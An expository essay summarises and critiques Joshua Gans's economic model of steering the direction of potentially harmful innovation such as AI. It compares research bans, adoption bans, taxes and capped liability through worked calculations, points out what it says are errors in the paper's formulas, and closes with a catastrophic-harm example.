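# Joshua Gans's model of regulating the direction of innovation, and what it implies for AI safety

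## The question Gans asks and how the model is built

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), by Joshua Gans, is an economic theory paper about how governments should deal with a new technology that may prove harmful. Such a technology can often develop along several paths, any of which may hurt people who neither make nor use it. Left alone, researchers and firms ignore that possibility because the harm falls on others (an externality, in economic terms). Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asks whether a regulator should steer research away from a path that may be harmful before anyone knows that it is, or wait for evidence and then make people pay for the damage. Artificial intelligence prompted the question, but Gans models a generic general-purpose technology, one that every part of the economy can use.

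The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as a working paper in July 2024, Gans revised it in January 2025, and the *Journal of Public Economics* published it the same year. His main finding, as he put it in the July abstract, was that sanctions applied after the fact, especially liability, do better than restrictions imposed in advance in "most scenarios". In January he weakened "most" to "many". In the July abstract he also wrote of "subtle insurance motives" in dividing research between paths. In the revised abstract he instead describes a motive to "double down on harmful technologies", which means putting more research into a path already known to be harmful so that its benefits come to exceed its harm. He also dropped from the abstract the claim that markets put too much research into the leading path, a result he now credits to earlier work by Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco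 Squintani. The abstract of the journal article, *Regulating the direction of innovation* (Gans, 2025), matches the January text except for one British spelling. The model described below is from the January 2025 revision.

### Why anyone would steer early

The case for acting early rests largely on history. The chemist Thomas Midgley developed both freon, a refrigerant, and the lead additive that stopped petrol engines from knocking. Freon released chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer, and leaded petrol spread lead pollution. Governments eventually forced a switch to substitutes that were more expensive at the time, and Gans adds that regulation also encouraged the research that made them viable. The switch away from petrol cars has taken far longer. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. Drivers have only recently begun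 returning to electric cars in large numbers, though people had known for decades that petrol cars polluted more.

Nuclear power best fits the fear of getting stuck. Early reactor designers could use ordinary ("light") water or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Gans, heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run and were probably safer, but nuclear submarines used light water, private companies then built light-water power stations, and the other designs fell behind. He draws on Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), a study of technological lock-in, in which a technology that may be inferior comes to dominate because it got ahead early.

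The history is more complicated than that. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives a simpler explanation of why rival designs failed in the United States, which is that light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable in government experiments and demonstration plants. Both explanations could be true, since a design with years of naval engineering behind it ought to do well in a trial. Gans also writes that safety fears after the Three Mile Island accident halted new nuclear construction. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, points out that utilities were already ordering very few reactors before the accident, and that they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. None of this affects the model, but it makes nuclear power weaker evidence for early steering than it appears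 in the paper's introduction.

Several economists have applied the lesson to AI anyway. Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, argued that firms and governments are developing AI in a way that empowers them against workers and citizens, and that policy should redirect the research. He conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial, but favoured acting because they might be impossible to reverse once they arrived. In a summary of the essay, he proposed a "precautionary regulatory principle", under which rules would slow the use of AI wherever large-scale use would make its harms hard to undo. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have too much incentive to build machines that replace workers, and too little to build machines that extend what workers can do. One of his examples is the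 US tax code, which taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital. He wants to correct this imbalance in incentives, not to slow AI down.

The demand has wide support. One statement calls for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", as quoted by mtslive in *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*. According to the Cato Institute, the statement's signatories include economists as far apart as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen.

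All of these proposals assume that someone can already tell which direction of innovation is better. Gans drops that assumption and asks what case for steering innovation remains.

### Two paths, equally suspect

The two paths in the model, which Gans calls architectures A and B, have the same prior probability μ of being harmful, where μ is at most one half. Neither is a safe alternative at the start, though a reader who comes to the model from this debate will probably expect a risky mainstream technology and a safe one that the market neglects. The risks are independent, so finding harm in A is no evidence about B. The paths come to differ only when research succeeds on one and not the other, or when harm appears.

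The closest paper to Gans's is Acemoglu and Lensman (2024). *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models a choice between an old technology that carries no risk of disaster and a new one that does, so the regulator can always keep a sector on the old technology while waiting to learn more. Gans's regulator has no riskless technology to fall back on. A sector that uses neither A nor B produces nothing, and pushing users off A moves them towards B, which may be just as bad.

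### Sectors, scientists and steps

The users of the technology are a continuum of sectors, numbered i from 0 to 1. A sector that adopts A produces (1 − i) times A's quality, and a sector that adopts B produces i times B's quality. Low-numbered sectors therefore suit A and high-numbered ones suit B. Sector 0.2 can have 80% of A's quality or 20% of B's. If every sector takes whatever gives it more, the dividing line between A's users and B's falls at

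Q_A / (Q_A + Q_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the two qualities. Equal qualities split the economy down the middle. If A is twice as good as B, two thirds of sectors use A. If B does not work at all, everyone uses A, including sector 0.95, which gets almost nothing out of it.

An architecture's quality starts at zero and rises by a fixed step, Δ, each time research on it succeeds. Each architecture can succeed at most once in each of two periods, so its final quality is 0, Δ or 2Δ. With Δ set to 1 for simplicity, the economy's total output is 1/2 when only A has made its first step and 3/4 when both architectures have, because each sector can then use the technology that suits it. A second working architecture therefore adds to output even if neither is harmful.

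The steps come from a fixed pool of scientists. A share s of them works on A and the rest work on B, and they can redistribute themselves at the start of each period. Research on A succeeds with probability h(s), and research on B with probability h(1 − s). Gans assumes that h rises with diminishing returns, so each added scientist raises a path's chance of success by less than the one before, and the last few add almost nothing. For example, if h(s) = √s, a quarter of the scientists gives a path a 50% chance of success and half of them gives it 71%. (Gans uses power functions of this kind for some of his policy results, although his general assumption requires h to flatten out completely at the top, which these functions don't do.) Because the pool is fixed, policy can't produce more research. It can only move scientists between paths or leave them idle.

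Sector i uses (1 − i) units of A and i units of B. If an architecture is harmful, each unit of use does damage δ to third parties; otherwise the damage is zero. The net social value of a unit of use is quality minus harm. Gans restricts δ to lie between Δ and 2Δ, and much of the paper depends on that restriction. For example, if Δ is 1 and δ is 1.5, a harmful architecture that has made one step yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per unit of use, so society would be better off without it. After a second step it yields 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, and society should use it despite the harm.

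That reversal is possible only because the damage stays at 1.5 while the quality doubles. In their main model, Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, reasoning that a more capable AI is more dangerous when misused. Gans treats growing damage as an extension, and says it removes the more complex trade-offs that interest him.

The cap on μ matters almost as much. If μ is at most one half and δ at most 2Δ, the expected harm μδ cannot exceed Δ, the value of a single step. With μ at 0.4 and δ at 1.5, for example, expected harm is 0.6 against a benefit of 1. So a planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises total benefit minus harm, would let people use any architecture that works in the first period, despite suspecting it might be harmful. Together, these assumptions largely settle the opening question. The planner has no reason to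 favour one path in advance, because the priors are equal, or to hold both back, because expected harm is low. So in the first period the unregulated market already does what the planner would do.

In the July 2024 version, μ could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Gans says he adopted the tighter limit for convenience. He argues that early use can still be worthwhile when μ is somewhat above that limit, because people find out whether a technology is harmful by using it. When μ is high enough, this learning no longer justifies early use.

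### Timing and prices

In each period, scientists choose a research path, the research succeeds or fails, and sectors then buy and use one of the available architectures. Use in the first period may reveal harm. The regulator acts at the start of the second period, using the evidence available by then, and use in the second period resolves any remaining doubt.

Each architecture has a single seller, owned by the scientists who worked on it, who share the revenue equally. The seller can charge each sector a different price, up to the difference in value between its product and that sector's next best option. If both architectures succeed in the first period, sector 0.2 gets a value of 0.8 from A and 0.2 from B, so it will pay at most 0.6 for A. If B has failed, it will pay up to 0.8.

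A quality step earns money for only one period, after which anyone can use it for free. In the second period, sector 0.2 can keep using the first version of A, worth 0.8, for free, so it will pay at most 0.8 for an improved version worth 1.6. This also matters for regulation, because a harmful first version stays available to any firm that wants it even if all research on that path stops.

In the model, firms can freely switch architectures and scientists can freely change fields. Gans justifies the assumption about scientists by supposing that the periods are long. That assumption doesn't quite fit his historical cases, most of which show how hard it is to switch. The only reason to stay on a path in the model is the lead in quality that the path has built up.

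### Learning by using

Gans's most distinctive assumption is that people learn about harm only through real-world adoption. Let I be the share of sectors that use an architecture in the first period. If harm shows up, the matter is closed: the architecture is harmful with certainty, and there are no false alarms. If nothing shows up, the probability of harm falls from μ to

μ̃ = μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)].

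This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It assumes that evidence of harm appears with probability I if the architecture is harmful, and never appears if it is harmless. A harmful architecture therefore shows no evidence of harm with probability 1 − I. The numerator is the probability that the architecture is harmful and no evidence appears, and the denominator is the total probability that no evidence appears, whether the architecture is harmful or harmless.

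If μ = 0.4 and half the sectors use the architecture, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the updated probability is 0.25. With full use, the numerator is zero, so a single period without visible harm proves the architecture safe. With no use, the probability stays at 0.4.

Only a few values of I can come up in the first period, since each architecture has then made either one step or none. If no harm appears, the possibilities (leaving out the mirror image in which only B succeeds) are these:

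| First-period research | Share using A | Share using B | Probability A is harmful | Probability B is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only A succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A "safe path" first appears in the middle row. It counts as safe because of luck in research and because A then caused no harm. If A had been harmful, universal use would certainly have exposed it.

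That is an optimistic view of how harm comes to light. In Gans's own first example, the world used CFCs for decades before anyone connected them with the ozone layer, so wide use without visible damage was little evidence that they were safe. The formula can fit if the first period is long enough, but then the regulator doesn't act until very late, in the second period, after a lot of harm has been done.

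Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on use. In their model, the probability of disaster falls with each month that passes without one, however few sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. A regulator in their model therefore loses little information by going slowly. In Gans's model, going slowly limits learning, because people learn nothing about a technology that nobody uses. In a companion paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans found that learning through adoption generally favours faster adoption, because adoption reveals harms.

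Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the companion paper, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. It also requires that the deployment be reversible, since evidence of harm is of little use to people who can no longer act on it. Acemoglu and Lensman include some chance that a sector cannot abandon a technology it has adopted, and suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm students. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, every sector can drop a harmful architecture at the start of the second period and lose only the architecture's output.

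## Where researchers go, and where they should go

In the first period the two paths offer scientists the same prospects. If research succeeds on only one path, the scientists on it share revenue of Δ/2. If it succeeds on both, each group shares Δ/4, because the sellers compete for customers. A scientist's expected earnings are the path's chance of success times that revenue, divided by the number of scientists on the path. Scientists move to whichever path pays more per head until average pay is equal, which here means half on each. They also split evenly in the second period if both paths have made a step or neither has.

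### The pull of the leader

Things change when A has made its first step and B has failed. Everyone can now use the first version of A for free, so A's scientists can only charge for an improvement. That still pays better than getting B to work at all:

| Second-period research | Revenue on A | Revenue on B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | Δ/2 | 0 |
| Only B succeeds | 0 | Δ/4 |
| Both succeed | 5Δ/12 | Δ/6 |

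If only A succeeds, every sector upgrades and pays the full value of the extra step. If only B succeeds, it competes with a free product that suits half the economy better. If both succeed, B keeps only the one-third of sectors that suit it best, and its scientists must charge low prices even there.

Gans gives no worked example, so the research shares that follow are new calculations from his formulas, with Δ = 1, δ = 1.5 and, unless stated otherwise, h(s) = √s. If the scientists split evenly, one working on A would expect to earn about 0.62 and one working on B about 0.27. So scientists move from B to A until 88% of them work on A and everyone expects to earn about 0.50. As Gans points out, this crowding happens even though scientists in the model can switch freely.

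Crowding can be efficient. Each revenue figure in the table equals what the advance adds to the economy's output, given what happens on the other path, because the seller can charge every sector a different price. For example, if A doesn't advance, B's first step raises output from 1/2 to 3/4 and earns 1/4. If neither architecture could do any harm, a planner in this example would also put 88% of scientists on A.

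### Average and marginal returns

That agreement depends on the choice of h. Scientists look at the average return on a path, since they share the revenue equally, while the planner looks at the marginal return, which is what one more scientist adds. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, showed that this difference alone can misdirect research, even when innovators receive the full social value of their discoveries.

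They illustrate the point with two researchers and two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 2 and the other 1, and that a lone researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, while two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If both choose the valuable problem, they share an expected reward of 1/2 × 2 = 1, or 0.5 each. Switching to the other problem would bring only 0.375, so both stay. But the second researcher adds only 1/8 × 2 = 0.25 to the expected total. The other 0.25 of that researcher's expected reward comes at the first researcher's expense. Society would do better if they split up, because the expected total would be 1.125 instead of 1.

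Patents don't help, because they reward people for solving a problem but don't give anyone ownership of a problem that is still open. In a rough calculation with many problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the best allocation of researchers could produce about 20% more value than the competitive one. They think the losses over time, as researchers rush to the best open problems, could be far larger.

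The distortion vanishes if h is a power function, h(s) = sᵃ with a between 0 and 1. The marginal return is then

h′(s) = a·sᵃ⁻¹ = a × h(s)/s,

which is a fixed fraction of the average. With √s the fraction is one half on both paths, however many scientists each has, so people who equalise average returns equalise marginal returns without meaning to. Gans uses power functions in order to study harm by itself. That is a reasonable thing to do, but such functions never flatten out at the top. He shows that if the ratio of marginal to average return falls steadily as a path gains scientists, the market puts too many of them on the leader.

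The quarter circle h(s) = √(1 − (1 − s)²) has the shape Gans requires. With this function and no harm, the market puts about 82% of scientists on the leader, while the planner puts about 67% there. This is a large error, and it does not appear when h(s) = √s.

Other economists find fault with the market for different reasons. In *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), firms race to easy but less valuable projects, and also choose difficult ones where they can keep more of the value. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) argues that technologies nobody can sell yet get too little research, because somebody else will probably have improved on an invention by the time there is a market for it. Gans's lagging path doesn't have that problem, since its scientists can sell their product as soon as it works.

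### Both paths work and one is harmful

Suppose that both architectures advanced a step in the first period, and that use has revealed harm from A but none from B. (Gans calls the harmful one B in this case, but the paths are symmetrical.) The harm doesn't change what scientists choose, so they still split evenly between the two. Gans's Proposition 1 is that the planner moves scientists towards B but leaves some on A.

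A numerical example shows why B is favoured. If μ is 0.4, the updated probability that B is harmful is 0.25, and its expected harm is 0.375 per unit. B is worth using even without further progress, so all of its second step is gain. A's second step raises its net value from −0.5 to +0.5, so half of that step only offsets harm. Total value is 0.81 if only B advances and 0.42 if only A does.

The planner keeps some scientists on A because B serves some sectors badly. Sector 0.1 gets a net value of only 0.16 from a twice-improved B, but would get 0.45 from a twice-improved A, even after subtracting the harm. Gans calls this a "doubling-down effect". It is tiny in the example, where the planner puts between 1% and 2% of scientists on A, enough for about a 12% chance of success. Even that share depends partly on assuming an h that makes the first scientists on a path enormously productive. Under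 that assumption, every path that might be useful gets some scientists.

### Only the leader works

Proposition 2 covers the case where A made its step and B did not. Every sector then used A, so everyone knows for certain whether it is harmful, while B is as suspect as it was at the start. The table adds this case to the previous one:

| After the first period | Planner's share for A, μ = 0.2 | Planner's share for A, μ = 0.4 | Market's share for A |
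|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, A harmful | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Only A works, A harmless | 97% | over 99% | 88% |
| Only A works, A harmful | 13% | 80% | 88% |

When A is harmless, the planner always favours it. Most sectors will use A anyway, so they all gain from an advance in it, whereas B starts from nothing and might turn out to be harmful. The market puts too few scientists on A in this case, because the people working on B ignore the harm it might do.

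This fits poorly with Gans's conclusion that market forces tend to produce an "inefficiently high concentration of research effort" on leading paths. The quarter-circle function, which brings back the crowding error, only partly supports his conclusion. With that function and a harmless leader, the planner wants 77% of scientists on A if μ is 0.2 and 88% if μ is 0.4, compared with the market's 82%. The market can therefore put too many or too few scientists on A, and a policy of always promoting the laggard would sometimes make things worse.

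When A is harmful, the planner compares two ways out. If only A advances, every sector uses it despite the harm, for a total value of ½(2Δ − δ). If only B advances, every sector drops A and takes a chance on B, for an expected value of ½(Δ − μδ). The first is larger when

μ > (δ − Δ)/δ.

The planner puts more than half the scientists on A when μ is above that threshold, and more than half on B when it is below. In the example the threshold is 1/3. Success on A alone is worth 0.25. Success on B alone is worth 0.20 if μ is 0.4, and 0.35 if μ is 0.2. The planner puts 80% of the scientists on A in the first case and 13% in the second, even though these values differ only modestly.

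The planner sends 80% of scientists to A, which is surprising because A is certainly harmful and B is more likely than not to be harmless. The reason is A's head start. One more success would give A twice the quality that B would reach with its first success, enough to outweigh the known damage A would still do. B would also have a 40% chance of doing the same damage.

Once the prior μ passes about 0.43, the planner wants more scientists on the harmful path than the unregulated market puts there. At μ = 0.5, the planner wants 97% of scientists on that path, while the market puts 88% there. In Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023), research leans too far towards the damaging technology when nobody has to pay for the damage, as with fossil fuels, but there the alternative is cleaner. If the alternative may be just as dirty, scientists who ignore harm overrate both paths, and they can overrate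 the less advanced one by more.

The exact shares are less reliable than the threshold. With the quarter-circle function, the threshold is still 1/3, but the planner's share for A rises much less steeply, from 37% to 59% as μ goes from 0.2 to 0.4. The market's allocation of scientists greatly reduces expected value mainly when the neglected path is probably safe. If the planner controlled which architecture people use but left the scientists' split at the market's 88%, the loss (with √s again) would be about 16% of expected value at μ = 0.2 and under half a percent at μ = 0.4.

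### What doubling down depends on

The argument needs research that adds benefit without adding harm, as when an engine gets more work out of the same fuel.

The case for doubling down also depends on the harm being moderate. When δ is barely above Δ, the threshold is close to zero and the planner nearly always doubles down on a harmful leader. At δ = 1.9 the threshold is 0.47. As δ approaches 2Δ, the top of Gans's range, the threshold rises to one half, the highest value he allows μ to take. There is then almost no case for doubling down, because success on A would barely outweigh the damage and B would be the better choice even with a high risk of harm.

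A less obvious requirement is that a unit of damage to third parties counts exactly as much as a unit of output to users. At μ = 0.4, success on A alone brings output of 1 and certain damage of 0.75, while success on B alone brings output of 0.5 and expected damage of 0.30. The planner prefers A by 0.05, even though its expected damage is two and a half times as large. Counting damage about 12% more heavily than output would reverse the ranking. That doesn't seem eccentric, since the people who suffer the damage neither make nor use the technology, and nobody in this calculation compensates them.

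Finally, the planner has to be able to stop people from using A if the research fails. With 80% of scientists working on A, the research fails about one time in ten, leaving A's quality too low to outweigh its harm. The planner would then withdraw A, but users would keep using it if allowed, because the first version is free and the harm falls on someone else.

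## Bans, taxes and liability compared

After the first period, a planner may want to move scientists from one path to the other and also stop people from using a harmful first version. Gans shows in Proposition 3 that a single tax can do both if h is a power function. Charging each seller on both paths the expected harm from its product leads users and scientists to choose as the planner would.

Suppose again that only A has worked, that it has proved harmful, and that Δ = 1, δ = 1.5 and μ = 0.4. A's seller owes a tax of 1.5 per unit of use. B's seller owes μδ = 0.6, because B may be harmful too. After tax, a twice-improved A is worth 0.5 per unit and a first version of B is worth 0.4. If only A succeeds, its scientists earn 0.25, and if only B succeeds, its scientists earn 0.20. The planner puts these same values on the two advances. So with h(s) = √s, 80% of scientists choose A, as the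 planner wants, although the regulator hasn't told anyone what to work on.

Gans points out that this result isn't obvious, because an improved architecture competes with its own free predecessor. But the tax falls on both versions. If the old version is still worth using after tax, both become more expensive by the same amount, and the seller of the new one keeps Δ per unit whatever the tax rate. Collecting the tax on the old version could be awkward in practice, since no one earns anything from it any more. The tax also corrects only for harm, so if h flattens out, scientists would still crowd onto the leading path.

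### What the regulator can't do

Gans then rules out this ideal tax because he thinks a government would find it hard, practically or politically, to tax an architecture that nobody has used yet, or one that people have used without visible harm. His regulator can therefore act only on known harm, which in the example means taxing A but not B.

Gans also assumes limited liability, which caps penalties at the value gained from using the technology. After two improvements, A is worth 2 per unit, which is enough to cover damage of 1.5. The first version of B is worth only 1, so at most 1 can be recovered even if B does 1.5 of damage. (One passage in the paper gives the cap as δ, but the later discussion makes clear that it is Δ.) The cap would be lower if courts held only the seller or only the user liable. Gans assumes that they hold both liable, so damages can be recovered from the product's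 whole value.

### The two bans

A research ban stops all further work on A. Every scientist moves to B, but users can keep the free first version of A. Half the economy still uses A if B succeeds, and everyone does if B fails. The ban therefore leaves the harmful version in use and blocks the one advance that could have made A worth using.

An adoption ban stops people from using A. Scientists can't earn anything from A, so they all move to B without being ordered to. Research is the same as under a research ban, but nobody uses the harmful first version, so an adoption ban always does better (Proposition 4). The drawback is that everyone has to use B, even in sectors it suits badly, and nobody produces anything if B fails.

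### A tax on the known harm

The Pigouvian tax charges A's users 1.5 per unit, the full damage they do. A's first version is worth only 1, so nobody pays the tax to use it, and the tax works like an adoption ban while A stays at its first step. If A makes a second step, some sectors will pay the tax and use it. These sectors are better off with A, because they choose it after paying for all of its harm, even though B looks better than it is. The tax therefore does at least as well as an adoption ban, which is Proposition 5.

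Charging A for all of its harm discourages A too much when B is charged nothing for its possible harm. With μ at 0.4, B's expected net value is 0.4 per unit, but its users and scientists treat it as worth 1. If both paths succeed, a third of sectors choose A, while the planner would want five ninths to. The gap is larger in research, where only about 3% of scientists work on A. That share is the same at μ = 0.2 as at μ = 0.4, because B's risk doesn't affect anyone's earnings. The planner wants more scientists on A in both cases, and far more when B's risk is higher, so moving more scientists to A would raise expected value (Proposition 6).

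One remedy is to tax A at less than its full harm. How much less depends on which research succeeds, so the regulator has to wait for the results before setting the rate. In Proposition 7, Gans gives formulas for the best tax on A. If A has made two steps and B one, the tax per unit is

Δδ(1 − 2μ̃) / (Δ − μ̃δ).

In the example, B is new, so μ̃ is still 0.4 and the tax is 0.75, half of A's harm. At that tax, five ninths of sectors use A.

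His formula for the case where both architectures have made two steps is wrong. It has 1 − 3μ̃ in place of 1 − 2μ̃. If both had worked in the first period and only A had proved harmful, μ̃ would be 0.25 and the printed formula would give a tax of 0.6. At that rate 41% of sectors would use A, while the planner wants 24%. The full tax of 1.5 would come much closer, at 20%. Solving for the planner's split gives

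2Δδ(1 − μ̃) / (2Δ − μ̃δ),

or about 1.38. Gans also remarks that the best policy may sometimes be a subsidy to A. That doesn't follow from the corrected formulas, since neither tax goes below zero while μ̃ is at most one half.

Getting use right after the event does not get research right either, though Gans says it does for power functions. In the example, with μ at 0.4, about half the scientists would work on A under this adjustable tax, well short of 80%. B's scientists would still earn 0.5 from succeeding alone, although their advance is worth only 0.2 to society. Even so, the tax would raise expected value from 0.22 to about 0.26.

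### Paying after the harm

Liability can apply to B because use in the second period reveals whether B is harmful, so the regulator doesn't have to act on suspicion. If B does damage, its users and seller pay, and they consider this when they choose. If liability were uncapped, they would expect to pay μδ, the same as under the ideal tax, and the outcome would match the planner's. Gans notes that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also found liability to be optimal in their model of AI regulation, provided it was unlimited.

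With the cap, B's users expect to pay μΔ, which is 0.4 in the example instead of 0.6. B still looks better than it is, but by less than under the tax. About 24% of scientists work on A. Liability always does at least as well as the Pigouvian tax (Proposition 8), because a partial price on B's risk is better than none.

The paper's summary table has a sign error at this point. When both paths succeed after only A had worked before, A is worth 2Δ − δ to its users after the penalty, and B is worth (1 − μ)Δ. The share of sectors using A should therefore be

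(2Δ − δ) / (3Δ − δ − μΔ).

Gans prints +μΔ in the denominator, as in the July 2024 version. With the sign corrected and μ at 0.4, the share is 0.45, between the tax's 0.33 and the planner's 0.56. The printed formula gives 0.26, which would make liability worse than the tax for any given split of scientists and contradict Proposition 8. The appendix also leaves the expected penalty out of what B's scientists earn, but the calculations below include it.

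Liability does better than the tax in Gans's model because he assumes the regulator can't tax a product until it has been shown to be harmful. A government that could tax B at 0.6 on suspicion alone would reach the planner's outcome, which capped liability doesn't. So the result is a reason to prefer liability where politics or law rules out such an early tax, but it doesn't show that waiting is better in itself.

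### The ranking in numbers

Gans doesn't put numbers on the ranking, so the figures here are new calculations from his model, with the corrections above. They cover the case where only A has worked and has proved harmful. This table gives second-period output minus expected harm for each research result when μ is 0.4:

| Policy | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Neither succeeds |
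|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | – | – | −0.038 | −0.250 |
| Adoption ban | – | – | 0.200 | 0 |
| Tax on A | 0.317 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Capped liability | 0.334 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Planner | 0.339 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0 |
| No policy | 0.333 | 0.250 | −0.038 | −0.250 |

The next step is to weight each result by its probability, which depends on where the scientists go. Under liability, for example, 24% of them work on A, so A succeeds with probability √0.24 = 0.49 and B with probability √0.76 = 0.87. Both succeed 43% of the time, only A 6%, only B 44%, and neither 7%. The expected value is 0.43 × 0.334 + 0.06 × 0.250 + 0.44 × 0.200, or about 0.247. Under either ban everyone works on B, which is then certain to succeed with this h. The same steps give the other results:

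| Policy | Scientists on A, μ = 0.2 | Expected value, μ = 0.2 | Scientists on A, μ = 0.4 | Expected value, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | 0% | 0.075 | 0% | −0.038 |
| Adoption ban | 0% | 0.350 | 0% | 0.200 |
| Tax on A | 3% | 0.363 | 3% | 0.218 |
| Capped liability | 8% | 0.367 | 24% | 0.247 |
| Planner | 13% | 0.368 | 80% | 0.269 |
| No policy | 88% | 0.280 | 88% | 0.251 |

The four instruments rank in the order Gans gives, but the choice among the top three makes little difference when B is probably safe. Moving from an adoption ban to liability adds less than 5% at μ = 0.2 and about 24% at μ = 0.4.

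Gans's ranking leaves out doing nothing, which at μ = 0.4 narrowly beats all four instruments. The unregulated market lets people use a harmful first version of A, but it also keeps 88% of scientists on A, close to what the planner wants. Users ignore the harm from both architectures, so their errors in choosing between them partly cancel, and taxing only one can be worse than taxing neither. If both paths succeed, two thirds of sectors choose A without any policy, which is closer to the planner's five ninths than the one third that choose it under the tax.

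As μ rises, doing nothing overtakes the adoption ban at about 0.32, the tax at about 0.34 and liability at about 0.39. Its advantage over liability at μ = 0.4 is too small to rely on, since liability is ahead by 0.292 to 0.291 with the quarter-circle function. At μ = 0.5, doing nothing is better with either function. This doesn't contradict Gans's propositions, which compare the four instruments only with each other, but it means that the best of the four isn't always worth adopting.

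Proposition 8 also depends on what users do when they are indifferent between using a technology and stopping. Under the tax, using the first version of A means paying 1.5 for something worth 1, so nobody uses it. Under capped liability the penalty is exactly 1, so users break even, and Gans assumes that they stop. If they kept using it whenever research failed on both paths, liability's expected value at μ = 0.2 would fall from 0.367 to 0.360, just below the tax's.

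The instruments compare differently when both architectures worked in the first period. If both have proved harmful, the tax and liability both achieve the planner's value of 0.291, because the regulator can charge for harm on both paths. Doing nothing gives 0.190, and an adoption ban gives zero because it shuts down the whole technology. A research ban gives −0.375. (The appendix has ½(Δ − δ) here, or −0.25, but the fraction should be ¾ because two working architectures serve the economy better than one.) If only A has proved harmful and μ was 0.4 at the start, an adoption ban gives 0.813 against the planner's 0.816, so another instrument could add at most 0.003. The research ban gives 0.583, less than the 0.605 from doing nothing, and it does worse than doing nothing in every other case of the example too.

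### Why other models favour limits

Other economists have found support for hard limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a firm that privately learns about the harms of its technology while developing it. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, or how quickly, and wants the policy with the best worst-case outcome. That policy is a fixed fee, no further tax on research, and then a quota that the firm may not exceed.

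In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a tax proportional to research can go badly wrong. If the danger is a rare disaster, each further step without one makes the firm slightly more optimistic, just enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. The losses under the tax can be arbitrarily large, whereas the quota limits them. Gans's regulator can work out the right price because everyone in his model has the same information and knows how large the harm would be, and because Gans judges policies by their average result. Koh and Sanguanmoo also note that Gans allows liability for past harm, while they don't.

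The limits they favour are also less rigid than Gans's bans. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add learning that comes from waiting. They find that the policy that does best in the worst case is a cap on how fast a firm may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

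Gans's adoption ban fails that test, as he acknowledges in a footnote. If A made its second step despite the ban, the regulator would want to lift the ban. Scientists who foresaw this would have a reason to work on A. Gans assumes that the regulator keeps its word, but this assumption makes a large difference in the example. If everyone expected the regulator to lift the ban once A made its second step, 86% of scientists would work on A. Expected value would fall from 0.350 to 0.300 at μ = 0.2. At μ = 0.4 it would rise from 0.200 to 0.266, which is higher than under liability and almost as high as under the planner.

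## Where the result stops holding, and what that means for AI safety

The comparisons so far assume that the harm δ lies between one quality step, Δ, and two. Gans briefly considers values outside that range near the end of the paper. If δ is below Δ, even the first version of a harmful architecture does more good than harm, so there is no case for banning it, though a regulator may still want to move users towards a less harmful path. If δ is above 2Δ, a harmful architecture is never worth using, however well the research goes. Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for banning its use, research on it, or both, and his conclusion says that prohibitions "may become optimal".

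Gans doesn't work out the high range, but the running example covers it if Δ stays at 1 and δ rises to 2.5. Only A has worked, and it has proved harmful. Even a twice-improved A is worth only 2 per unit, so nobody will pay a tax of 2.5 to use it. Under capped liability the penalty takes the whole 2, and Gans assumes that users who merely break even stop. Either way, everyone abandons A and every scientist moves to B, as under an adoption ban. Liability therefore loses its advantage over a ban, and it still depends on the assumption about users who break even, which a ban doesn't.

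### A catastrophic case

That tie matters only while B is worth trying. Suppose instead, for illustration, that Δ = 1, δ = 10 and μ = 0.3. One unit of use of an untested architecture brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 3, so society loses 2. A user whose penalty can't exceed the value of the technology expects to pay 0.3 × 1, and so gains 0.7. After a second step, with the harm still uncertain, society would lose 1 and the user would gain 1.4.

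With the cap in place, the size of the harm no longer affects the user's calculation, because the user keeps 70% of the value whether δ is 10 or 10,000.

The other instruments don't help, because Gans lets the regulator use them only against an architecture already known to be harmful, so the regulator can't act against either one in the first period. If A then proves harmful, banning or taxing it pushes everyone to B, where society loses 2 per unit of use on average. Acting on mere suspicion would work, either through a ban or through a charge of 3 per unit, which Gans set aside as impractical.

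Liability could stop the user only if the user and seller together could pay at least Δ/μ, which here is 3.3 times the value of the use. They would have to be able to pay more if the catastrophe were less likely. At a probability of 1%, they would need 100 times the value of the use.

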